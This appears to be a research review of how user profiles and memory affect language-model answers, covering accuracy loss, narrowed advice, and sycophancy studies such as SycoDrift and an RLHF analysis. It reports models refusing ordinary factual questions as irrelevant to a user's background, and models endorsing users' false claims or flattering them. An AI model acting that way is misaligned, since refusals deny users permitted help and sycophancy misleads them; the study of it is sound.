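Suppose the nurse in the example record asks, "What is 1,000 divided by 8?" The model could ignore the profile and answer "125". It could also add that a one-litre drip running over eight hours delivers 125 millilitres an hour, which is harmless, although a user who prefers brevity might not want it. But if the model replies "about 42 drops a minute", this is interference, because the profile has changed the answer. That figure is correct for the same drip at 20 drops per millilitre, but the nurse didn't ask about a drip.

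The case is hard because the nurse may well be setting up a drip, in which case the illustration would help, but the request alone doesn't show this. Evaluators therefore have to count wrong answers separately from unnecessary references to the user.

### Wrong answers and unnecessary references

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how personalization affects models' answers, using a framework called PRISK. Each user profile has ten attributes: age, gender, marital status, profession, economic status, education, physical health, mental health, emotional state and a stated preference. Each user also has synthetic past conversations that are related to the question but don't help answer it. Thirteen models answered questions with no user information, with the profile alone, with passages from past conversations alone,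 and with both.

The main results are three scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. For relevance, a judge model gives 100 to a response that uses the profile only where the question calls for it, and 0 to one that names attributes with no bearing on the question. For range, the score is the share of useful options that the response includes. For neutrality, it reflects how far an assessment stays balanced instead of leaning towards the user's view. The averages were:

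| Score | No user information | Profile | Past conversations | Both | Drop with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 | 45.9 |
| Range | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 | 41.7 |
| Neutrality | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 | 61.7 |

Many of the low relevance scores went to correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained the difference between GDP and GNP to a retired police officer, then compared GDP to crime statistics "given your background". It also explained a balance sheet to a student and added a note about new parenthood, financial anxiety and lost sleep.

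Wang and colleagues separately tested three of the models on standard questions about school mathematics, common sense and academic subjects. Adding a profile lowered exact-match accuracy by up to 4.3%.

The drops in relevance and accuracy aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that personalization harms relevance ten times as much as accuracy. The drip illustration would not lower the exact-match accuracy of the nurse's response, but it could lower the relevance score from 100 to 0. Without a profile, the relevance score is near 100 almost automatically, because a model can't refer to a profile it hasn't seen. The 4.3% is also the largest loss among three models given only a profile, whereas 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 are average drops in points for 13 models given both kinds of information.

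The exact sizes of the drops are also doubtful. In a later check, Wang and colleagues varied the number of retrieved passages. When they used three, as in the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 51.0 for relevance, compared with 15.6 earlier, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.0, compared with 79.1. This reverses the order of the two models, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Past conversations seem to harm relevance much less than profiles do. However, the profile went into every prompt, while past conversations were retrieved only when a router classified the request as needing them, so some of the difference may be due to the router.

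Human annotators didn't find the responses much less useful with user information added. In the relevance test, the average usefulness rating rose from 3.1 out of 5 with no user information to 3.6 with both kinds. It fell slightly in the other two tests, from 4.6 to 4.3 for range and from 3.9 to 3.8 for neutrality. People may like the references to user information, or they may have no way to notice that options were left out.

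### Narrower lists of options

To measure range, Wang and colleagues combined 100 requests for advice with 50 personas. For each request, they pooled the options from all the responses into a set V, and a model then marked the subset A that would be useful to a given user. If C is the set of options in a personalized response and C₀ the set in an unpersonalized one, then:

coverage rate = |C| / |V|

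useful-item recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|

relative coverage = |C| / |C₀|

where | | stands for the number of options in a set. Suppose the nurse asks for ways to earn extra money. There are 20 options in all, and 12 would suit the nurse. The unpersonalized response lists 10 options. The personalized one lists 6, of which 5 are suitable. Its coverage rate is 30%, its useful-item recall is 42% and its relative coverage is 60%. The range scores in the table above are useful-item recall.

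A fourth measure, the attribute exclusion rate, is meant to detect omissions that depend on who the user is. For one option and one attribute, it is

Pr(useful but missing | has the attribute) − Pr(useful but missing | lacks it)

In a case study of two requests with 20 personas each, 33 of the 40 personalized responses covered fewer options than the unpersonalized one. The response for a teenage musician covered 13% as many. For the request about extra income, responses mostly suggested online surveys and small digital tasks to users aged 22 or under, suggested more handicrafts to women, and were less likely to suggest consulting to users in poor health.

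Wang and colleagues interpret a high exclusion rate as evidence that the attribute causes the omission, but the measure can't establish causation. Young users, for example, are more likely to be students, so occupation rather than age could explain the result. The measure can also be positive when the model treats everyone alike. Suppose consulting would suit every nurse but only half of other users, and the model leaves it out half the time for everybody. The model then omits a suitable option for 50% of nurses and 25% of other users, a difference of 25 points.

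A shorter list isn't always worse. The nurse's profile gives weight to brevity, which is a reason to list fewer options, but a response with only the best three would still score low on recall. Omissions are worrying when a stereotype keeps a user from learning of a good option.

### Assessments that lean towards the user's view

The neutrality score covers questions such as how to evaluate a philosopher, asked by users whose profiles state a view on the subject. GPT-5.4 told a user who considered German Idealism deliberately obscure that Hegel was influential but often "seems to turn insight into fog". The results table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score falling from 55.1 without a profile to 0.9 with one, but the paper's text gives the same figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

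When Wang and colleagues reversed a stated preference for A over B, 94.8% of the responses flipped to the opposite side, which is the best evidence that the preference causes the lean. Three models scored only 49 to 55 with no profile, so the score must also reflect something other than the user's view.

A second test of agreement in PRISK uses posts from a Reddit forum where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with the poster 67.5% of the time without a profile, and adding a profile raised that rate by 19.5%. Controlled studies of agreement test this tendency more directly.

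### Questions with one correct answer

Larger losses of accuracy appear when the user description has nothing to do with the question. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, put a first-person description before factual questions from five datasets. Some descriptions fitted the question, such as a trainee in the relevant field, and others came at random from a large collection. These are some of the accuracy figures:

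| Model and questions | No description | Fitting description | Random description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, biomedical | 40.2% | 47.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, biomedical | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, biomedical | 45.1% | 47.8% | 41.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, trivia | 87.6% | 85.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trivia | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.3% |

Many of the errors were refusals rather than false statements. When the user was described as a Colombian swimmer and asked who invented the hovercraft, the model replied that the question didn't seem related to the user's background. It named the inventor when there was no description. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which the random description had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them the model said it didn't know the answer, and in 206 it refused on the grounds that the question was irrelevant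 to the user. The newer models in this test were much less prone to such errors, though all the models tested are now old.

On difficult science questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.7% with no user description, 53.8% for users described as advanced readers, and 48.5% for those described as reading at the lowest level. Simpler language shouldn't make an answer wrong, but reading level may not be the only cause of the drop, because the descriptions of low-level readers also mentioned things like being a young student.

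As with changes of template, average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports a breakage rate, which is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong when a preference is added. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and adding a preference makes 40 of those answers wrong, the breakage rate is 5%. If the preference also corrects 40 of the 200 wrong answers, accuracy stays at 80%.

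This test used relevant preferences, such as a wish for concise answers or practical examples. Breakage was about 5% for GPT-4.1, 11.5% for GPT-4o mini and 26% for Mistral 7B. Some of these answers might have changed on a rerun even without the preference, so the rates are probably upper limits on its effect.

A preference for brevity can cause errors by cutting short the reasoning that a complex question needs. For example, the nurse's brevity weight could affect a multi-step dose calculation, even though it seems to be purely about style. A model that reasons at length before writing its response should be less vulnerable. On short questions about common misconceptions, though, preferences for concise and clear answers did the least damage, and requests for context or practical examples did more.

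### Chat histories, factual errors and steering

*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test called PFQABench, which has 1,000 questions for 500 users. Half of the questions require the user's chat history. The other half are factual questions on topics close to the history, but the history doesn't contain the answers, so a good system has to ignore it.

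Sun and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call entanglement. Let h be the model's activations for a question alone, and h′ its activations when the prompt also includes the user's history. The history shifts the activations by v = h′ − h. Suppose a direction f in the activation space represents the relevant fact. A shift at an angle θ to f moves the activations along f by ‖v‖ cos θ, which is zero when v is at right angles to f. For example, a shift of length 2 at 60 degrees moves them by 1. They claim that user histories generally cause shifts that are not at right angles to f, so adapting to the user also disturbs what the model treats as true.

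As evidence, the paper compares the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B's responses with and without the history, and finds them less similar where the history had led to a wrong answer. This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because a wrong answer uses different words from a right one and would have different activations anyway.

Their remedy, Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering, works in three steps:

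1. Find the layer where the history most affects the probability of correct answers.
2. Train a small classifier on that layer's activations to estimate the probability p that the history is distorting a fact.
3. Adjust the activations according to p while the model writes its response.

A hard version subtracts the whole shift v when p is above a threshold, which restores the activations the model would have had without the history. A soft version makes a gradual adjustment towards or away from typical activations for factual questions. A mixed version is soft below the threshold and hard above it. For Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved chat history, accuracy was:

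| Steering | Questions that need the history | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 8.8% |
| Hard | 25.6% | 80.8% |
| Soft | 36.0% | 31.2% |
| Mixed | 34.8% | 80.4% |

Across three models and four ways of supplying the history, mixed steering raised factual accuracy by 32 to 72 points and lowered accuracy on personal questions by at most 3.6 points. The hard version lowered accuracy on personal questions by up to 10 points.

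These gains are probably larger than an application would see. The prompts told the model to answer from the chat history or a summary of it, even when the question was about something else, which partly explains the low starting accuracy of 8.8%. The classifier's task was also easy, because it was trained on one half of the benchmark and tested on the other, and the benchmark's personal questions look quite different from its encyclopedia questions. The nurse's division problem, which may or may not be about a drip, would be harder to classify. Like other steering methods, this one doesn't work through a commercial API.

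Sun and colleagues also simulated learning, using small models as students and larger ones as teachers. Students of personalized teachers answered correctly 10.5% less often on average, and mixed steering recovered 7 points of this. But much of the gap could come from the teachers' instructions, because the personalized teachers were told to answer concisely from the chat history, while the ordinary teachers were told to explain each step to a beginner.

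### Preferences that don't apply to the request

Memory systems often supply user information that has nothing to do with the request. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,700 items about 20 users. The items cover irrelevant references, repetition of the same personal details across different questions, and excessive agreement. The models' overall scores were 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory than without it. These are relative changes, unlike the point drops in PRISK. For example, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 83.1 to 40.5 with a memory system called MemU, a drop of 42.6 points, or 51.3%.

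More elaborate memory systems generally did worse. On questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 without memory, 77.6 with plain retrieval and 38.0 with MemU, which writes summaries of the user. The systems almost always returned memories, even when none was close to the question. A stricter similarity threshold would remove some of these memories, but not those retrieved for the benchmark's bait questions, which look related to the user's interests but aren't about them. Hu and colleagues also found that each memory token received more than twice as much attention from the models as each question token.

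Models fine-tuned on realistic profiles can still bring in irrelevant details about the user. Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, trained models with profiles drawn from the posts of 826 people on Bluesky, a social network. Average scores rose on requests for advice, leisure and creative ideas, but the models sometimes treated the profile as something they had to use. One response to a question about hazardous incidents drew on the user's interest in Barbie and the anime series Tamako Market. Li and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The judge that scored the responses could see the profile, so it may have rewarded some unnecessary references.

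*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) separately examines how models decide whether a user's preference is relevant to a request. Its benchmark, RPEval, labels each preference as Ignore, Support or Dominate for each request. Support means the response should include the preference alongside general suggestions, and Dominate means the preference should determine the response. For example, a liking for strong rhythms should determine the response to a request for workout music, but a model should ignore it when the user wants help falling asleep.

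People correctly chose Ignore 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5 7B 6%, although the models' prompt included an instruction to judge whether each preference applied. When a request came with several preferences, people labelled all of them correctly in 73% of cases, but no model did so in more than 6%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but the evidence is mixed. The smallest model they tested did worst, and in PRISK the relevance scores of the Qwen3 models mostly improved with size. The low scores also contrast with Jang and colleagues' finding that models are good at identifying preferences to suppress. Those preferences were unsuitable for the recipient or the task, and may be easier to recognize than merely irrelevant ones.

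### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Akpinar and colleagues told models to act as objective question-answering assistants. On one set of short factual questions, this cut the effect of a random description on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 22% to 0.3%. Claude 3 Sonnet still lost 58% of its accuracy, compared with 89% without the instruction. Okite and colleagues tried worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and self-criticism, and found no consistent improvement.

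Asking the model to decide first whether it needs the profile works well for preventing superficial references to it. In PRISK, this raised Claude Haiku 4.5's relevance score from 15.6 to 91.0. Its range score rose only from 30.6 to 38.9, compared with 83.0 without user information, as a model can leave out the words "as a nurse" and still tailor its suggestions to a nurse.

Feng and colleagues' method, RP-Reasoner, uses the wording of a request as evidence of what the user wants. It lists possible intentions, such as "wants a plain number" and "wants a drip rate", and has the model write the request that a user with each intention would probably have made. It ranks the intentions by how closely these imagined requests match the real one, ranks them again by how plausible each is for this user, and picks the intention with the best combined rank. A nurse who wanted a drip rate would probably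 have mentioned a drip, so "What is 1,000 divided by 8?" suggests that the nurse wants the plain number.

On RPEval, the share of requests in which the response handled every preference correctly rose from 6.7% with step-by-step reasoning to 24.0% with RP-Reasoner. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, the share was 73% with RP-Reasoner, 48% with a plain prompt, and 13% with a simple reminder to judge relevance. Feng and colleagues also report that RP-Reasoner fixed about 80% of these failures, which overstates its contribution given the plain prompt's result.

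Developers can also leave the profile out of the step that produces the answer. In Okite and colleagues' Pref-Aligner, one model call answers the question without any preferences, and a second adapts the answer to the user. The share of responses that were wrong or failed to follow the preference fell from 20.9% to 18.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 9.0% to 6.5% for the 70B version. The second call can still introduce mistakes. For arithmetic, a program could compare the results before and after the rewrite and reject any rewrite that changes them.

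Leaving a field out of the prompt is the surest way to keep it from affecting the answer. An application could send the user's reading level with every request and their profession only with questions about health or work. But someone has to write these rules, and the rules will sometimes be wrong.

### The opposite error

A system that ignored every profile would do very well on most of these tests. Hu and colleagues treat the scores of models without memory as the upper limit. But such a system would define "subcutaneous" for the nurse every time, and in Akpinar and colleagues' experiment it would have missed the gain in biomedical accuracy that came with a fitting description.

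Hu and colleagues tested five ways of filtering or compressing memories before the model reads them. The most effective ones improved *OP-Bench* scores by up to 20%, but lowered scores on a test of remembering user facts by up to 8.5%. Methods that preserved memory improved *OP-Bench* scores by at most 6.7%. Feng and colleagues found that current models rarely ignore a preference they should use, and that RP-Reasoner made this error only slightly more common. The models they tested therefore seem to have room for more caution in applying preferences.

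How much caution is right depends on the cost of each mistake. Let r be the probability that a field is relevant to the request, B the benefit of using it when it is relevant, and H the harm of using it when it isn't. Using the field is worthwhile if

r · B > (1 − r) · H, or equivalently r > H / (B + H)

If mentioning the nurse's job unnecessarily is about as bad as missing a chance to help, the system should use the job whenever it is more likely than not to be relevant. If using the job wrongly could lead to a wrong infusion rate, and that is 99 times as bad as missing a chance to help, the system should use it only when it is more than 99% sure the job is relevant. Both thresholds can apply to the same response. The model could calculate the answer, 125, without seeing the profile, then use the lower threshold to decide whether to mention the drip.

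## When matching the user becomes inappropriate agreement

Suppose the nurse's profile includes the line "thinks vaccines are unsafe", and the nurse asks, "The measles vaccine does more harm than measles, doesn't it?" A personalized answer should be short, because the nurse prefers brevity, but it should still be no. The worry that personalization will produce a yes rests on an argument:

1. Developers train personalized models to produce responses that the user prefers.
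2. Users often prefer responses that agree with them, even when they are wrong.
3. Therefore, a model with more information about a user's preferences will agree with that user more often, even when the user is wrong.

Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), focuses more narrowly on inappropriate agreement, which it defines as endorsing what users claim, want or believe about themselves when the response should have corrected, qualified or challenged it. Agreeing with a true claim doesn't count, and neither does following a preference about form, such as a wish for short answers.

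A model could in principle adapt the form of its responses to the user without changing its factual claims. This is hard because a choice between two responses doesn't show the reason for it. If a user picks a short response that agrees with them over a long one that disagrees, we can't tell from that choice whether they preferred the brevity or the agreement.

### How training can reward agreement

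Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on preferences makes a model endorse false beliefs more often. As in the derivation of DPO, ideal training multiplies each response's starting probability by e raised to r/β and rescales. Let k be the starting probability that a response endorses the user's false belief, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average multipliers for endorsing and correcting responses. After training, the probability of endorsement is

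k·m₁ / ( k·m₁ + (1 − k)·m₀ )

The rate at which the model endorses the user's belief rises only if m₁ is larger than m₀. If the starting model endorses the belief 20% of the time, the rate rises to 40% when endorsing responses all score β higher than correcting ones, and falls to 8% when they score β lower. If the starting model almost never endorses the belief, training has little endorsement to amplify.

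Even if people prefer agreement in most comparisons, the reward learned from those comparisons may not favour it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward gap depends on the average log-odds of choosing the response that agrees with the user. Suppose people choose that response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, so the learned reward is higher on average for correcting the user.

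Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt they scored 64 responses that endorsed the wrong answer and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement with the user on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Rewarding preferred responses can therefore make a model either more or less likely to agree with a user's mistake.

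These reward models had no information about individual users. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person may share the mistake. They didn't test this, but if they are right, it matters for personalization methods, which usually learn from users' own choices.

A preference about tone can also become a reward for agreement when a judge model supplies the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values that they expected to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views". After training on these instructions, Llama 3.2 3B agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages on average, compared with 36.9% after training on instructions for the opposite values.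 For 20 randomly chosen values, the effect was an increase for some and a decrease for others. The risk therefore seems to depend on how someone defines "supportive".

### How much people prefer agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also graded responses on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The responses came from three datasets in which people compared responses: HH-RLHF, which used crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, which used the site's users; and Community Alignment, which used annotators in five countries.

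| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Both equal | Preferred response agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People tended to choose the more agreeable response, but often the user was right. For valid factual claims, the gaps in agreeableness were 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, the overall gaps shrank to 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points. However, for invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap in agreeableness was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment.

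This makes it doubtful that people generally reward flattery, but it doesn't rule out preference data as a cause of inappropriate agreement. A model might learn from examples with true claims that agreement is rewarded, then agree with false claims too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the data to test this.

Experiments with live assistants give the premise more support. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted a sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These people were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

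People may dislike disagreement more than they want extra agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave each participant one of four versions of an assistant for discussing policy or improving an email. Participants rated the version told to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they rated the openly sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary assistant, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. The policy topics included a four-day working week, where no position is provably wrong, so the ratings don't show that people want false factual beliefs confirmed.

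### Matching profiles in the Meta experiment

Many personalized systems add a user profile to the prompt of a frozen generator that was not trained on that user's choices. The argument applies to these systems only if the generator has already learned to treat user information as a reason to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 probe messages written for 953 synthetic personas. None of the messages contains a valid claim. In one, a student three days from a deadline has built a college application essay around an unsupported statistic about housing policies and mental health, and asks whether this is the right track.

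The experiment tested 14 models under 13 conditions. In three conditions, there was no earlier conversation, and the model received no profile, a matching one-paragraph profile, or the profile of a very different persona. In the other ten, the probe followed about 32,000 tokens of conversation. These ten covered five kinds of conversation, each with and without the matching profile. The table shows percentage-point changes in the rate of inappropriate agreement.

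| Conversation before the probe | Effect of the conversation alone | Further effect of a matching profile |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | +7.0 |
| Mathematics, science and coding | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| The persona's own chats | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| A different persona's chats | +2.2 | +2.8 |
| About half the persona's chats, half technical | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| About a tenth the persona's chats, the rest technical | +2.4 | +2.0 |

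With no conversation in between, a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, from an average of about 22%. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. It rose for opinions and self-assessments, and also for factual claims, where it increased by 5.15 points from 16.57%. A mismatched profile changed the overall rate by only 0.35 points, which is within the margin of error.

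Other people's chats raised agreement at least as much as the persona's own, so chats evidently don't need to match the user to have an effect. Profiles did need to match, but the design of the probes may explain why. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote each probe to exploit something about the persona, such as expertise that the user stretches to cover another field, so a matching profile can support part of the user's story. The researchers chose each mismatched profile to differ from the persona in age, gender, occupation, politics and race, so it may have contradicted the story. The experiment is good evidence about profiles that support a false claim, but weaker evidence about profiles unrelated to it.

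The argument also predicts a larger effect for users who like agreement. Two judge models rated how strongly each profile suggested that the user did. A rating one standard deviation higher went with an increase in the profile's effect on the odds of inappropriate agreement by a factor of only 1.07, whereas adding a matching profile multiplied the odds by about 1.58. This comparison is observational, but it suggests that most of the effect didn't come from models catering to users who like agreement. The profile may have made the claims more believable.

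The true rates are probably lower than the reported ones. Three of the researchers labelled 299 responses, and a majority of them marked 131 as inappropriate agreement. The grading model marked those 131 and 24 more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also expect smaller effects with real users, whose preferences are less clear from their profiles.

### Random profiles and wrong exam answers

Kelley and Riedl (2026) provide the most direct counterevidence in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. They gave nine models about 500 philosophy and 500 law questions, each with the statement "I strongly believe the answer is" followed by a wrong option. Some prompts also included a persona with randomly chosen demographics, personality traits and intelligence levels.

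In philosophy, the persona did not significantly change how often eight of the nine models agreed with the wrong answer. In law, it made no significant difference for seven, and Mistral Small agreed less often with the persona (57.2%) than without it (67.8%). The user's statement lowered accuracy far more than the persona did, by an average of 14 to 15 points without a persona and 15 to 16 points with one.

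A null result for one model is weak evidence here. With 500 questions per condition, a difference generally has to reach about 5 or 6 points to be significant, so the test could easily miss a rise the size of the 5.15 points found for factual claims in SycoDrift. But if all nine models had become that much more agreeable, the average loss of accuracy should have grown by more than a point.

Kelley and Riedl also asked a judge model to compare responses with and without a persona, where 50% means no difference. In personal advice, the judge found the personalized response more validating 65.8% of the time and more tentative 70.0% of the time, but more accepting of the user's framing only 26.8% of the time. With a persona, the models were therefore warmer and softer in tone but questioned the user's assumptions more often.

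In debates, the judge rated the personalized response more open to the user's position 70.4% of the time. Kelley and Riedl interpret this as a loss of independence, but the judge's instructions defined openness largely as hedging with words such as "might" and "perhaps". When one model defended a position over ten rounds, telling it the opponent's persona didn't significantly increase how often it switched sides. It switched more often only when the opponent also argued from personal experience, which changed the arguments as well as the user information.

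### Real conversations and memory profiles

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations instead of invented personas. For two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, averaging 90 each. Five models then answered ten requests for advice based on posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each request ended with some version of "Was I wrong?", and a response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

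The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile that a model wrote from that history. The changes are regression estimates in percentage points.

| Model | Rate with no context | Change with conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
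| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The profile column probably overstates the effect of the profiles themselves, because the profiles came with an instruction to personalize and the conversations did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the user information. Synthetic conversations about facts and writing tasks, with no real user, also raised agreement in some models, by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

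In a separate test, students rated how closely a model's political explanations reflected their views. Giving the model their conversations made no significant difference overall, but ratings rose by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the model had inferred the student's politics very accurately. This effect is milder than endorsing a falsehood, because the model was asked to explain one policy the government could adopt, and it can describe a policy the student likes without saying anything false.

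### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the messages they used. A wrong option in a law exam has no connection with whether the user is an extravert, so the persona gives the model no reason to accept it. SycoDrift bases its claims on the persona's life, and "Was I wrong?" is a question about the user's own conduct. A profile can seem more relevant the more directly a claim concerns the user.

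The definitions of agreement also differ. In the exam test, the model could reply only with a letter, so agreeing meant picking the wrong one. SycoDrift's grader also counts indirect agreement, such as leaving out a necessary correction or helping with a plan that assumes the claim is true. If profiles make responses gentler and more tentative, as Kelley and Riedl found, some corrections could become too weak to pass that grader, even though the same model would still pick the right letter on the exam. Benchmarks for memory systems add further definitions. Hu and colleagues, for example, include confirming a memory the system doesn't have.

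The kind of user information probably matters even when the requests are similar. Kelley and Riedl also used posts from the Reddit forum and found that random personas didn't change how much responsibility the models assigned to the poster. Jain and colleagues gave three models profiles of real students and an instruction to personalize, and found large increases in agreement. PRISK also found an increase in agreement when it used profiles with posts from the same forum. The models and scoring methods differed too, so the studies can't isolate the effect of the instruction, but the instruction is a plausible cause, and developers can easily remove it.

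Together, these experiments support a narrower claim than the original argument. Profiles can increase inappropriate agreement, mainly when they seem to support what the user claims or when the prompt pushes the model to use them. None of the experiments varied form alone, so they don't show that a stated preference about form, such as the nurse's brevity weight, has this effect.

### Where to place a profile and when to withhold it

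A memory system that loads a profile at the start of each conversation recreates the riskiest condition in the Meta experiment, because the user's first question comes right after the profile. Putting 32,000 tokens of text between the two reduced the profile's effect on agreement by 44% if the text was technical and by 74% if it was the persona's own chats. Adding text is still a poor remedy, because it would presumably also weaken the preferences the user wants applied, and chats themselves raise agreement.

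The experiment also doesn't show where else to put the profile, because it always kept the profile in the system prompt and varied only the text after it. A test of position would need to compare the same profile placed before and after the same conversation. Kelley and Riedl put the persona and the wrong answer in one short prompt and found little change, so placing the profile close to the question isn't enough to cause agreement.

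The evidence therefore better supports deciding when to include the profile than putting it in any particular position in the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest omitting the profile, or summarizing it differently, when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. *PersistBench* (2026) similarly counts it as a failure when beliefs or attributes stored in memory sway an answer that should be neutral and factual. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) also tests whether a system can update or limit a memory, which may be better than dropping it.

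For the question about measles, an application could send the nurse's reading level and brevity weight and withhold the belief about vaccines. The profession is harder to classify because it helps the model choose its vocabulary but could also make the nurse's claim seem more authoritative. The application could avoid this problem with Okite and colleagues' approach of answering first and then adapting the answer to the user.

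How much protection against inappropriate agreement is worthwhile depends on the model. Withholding the user's profile would have prevented very little of it in Claude 4.6 Opus and a lot in GPT-4o Mini. Developers can measure this for their own model by comparing its responses with and without the profile, as Jain and colleagues propose for detecting sycophancy. The comparison needs to use false claims that fit the users' profiles, since random ones might not reveal the problem.

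Withholding the profile doesn't change what users write in their messages. In SycoDrift, the average rate without a profile was 34.2% for messages that signalled little openness to disagreement and 14.0% for those that invited it. The nurse's question already reveals the belief about vaccines, and a model may agree with it for that reason alone. If the application also uses the stored belief, it could render it as "include the evidence on vaccine safety", which specifies what to cover without giving the model a position to endorse.

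## Trials with people

Many of the scores in earlier sections came from judge models, and many of the users were synthetic. Suppose a developer tests the nurse's record by having one model use it to write an answer and another use it to grade that answer. A high grade shows that the two models interpret the record alike, but not that the record describes the nurse. If the nurse set the brevity weight a year ago and now wants full answers, this test can't detect the change.

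Replacing the judge with a simulated nurse doesn't solve this, because the simulated preferences come only from the record or from a model's assumptions about nurses. Simulated users might still make the same choices as real ones, but developers can only find out by testing with real people.

### Attributes that models infer

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared models with people at three steps: inferring a user's attributes from past conversations, choosing the attributes relevant to a new request, and writing the response. The people were three hired annotators, who judged strangers' chat histories.

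For the first step, Llama 3.3 70B listed the attributes of 47 real users from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and of 30 synthetic users from three benchmarks. The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the attributes for the real users. GPT-5.4 then sorted 1,225 doubtful attributes by cause. It attributed 53.9% to overgeneralization, such as concluding from one translation request that the user is learning French, and 16.1% to confusing the task with the user, such as crediting someone with the marketing experience in a fictional cover letter.

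A small classifier trained on the annotators' labels caught 92.6% of the problematic attributes. In a test on 250 attributes, sending the flagged ones back to the model for revision raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%.

At the second step, each annotator marked about 20% of attributes as relevant to a request, while the five models marked 40–60%. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.60 between models, 0.43 between annotators, and 0.30 between a model and an annotator. So agreement among several judge models that an attribute matters is weak evidence that people would agree.

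For the third step, the models wrote responses using only attributes that most annotators had called relevant. Annotators compared these with generic responses on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means no preference. They rated 54.6% of the personalized responses no better than the generic ones. The annotators' average rating was 3.18, while the averages for the judge models ranged from 3.41 to 4.02. Several open-weight judge models rated responses higher when they had openings like "Given your interest in machine learning", but these openings made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings.

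The judges' ratings also had a correlation of at most 0.38 with the annotators' average, but the annotators' correlation with one another was only 0.33. People also find it hard to guess what a stranger would like, so the low correlation is weaker evidence against judge models than the inflated averages are. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal judge is the user in question.

### Fine-tuning and prompting in PRISM-X

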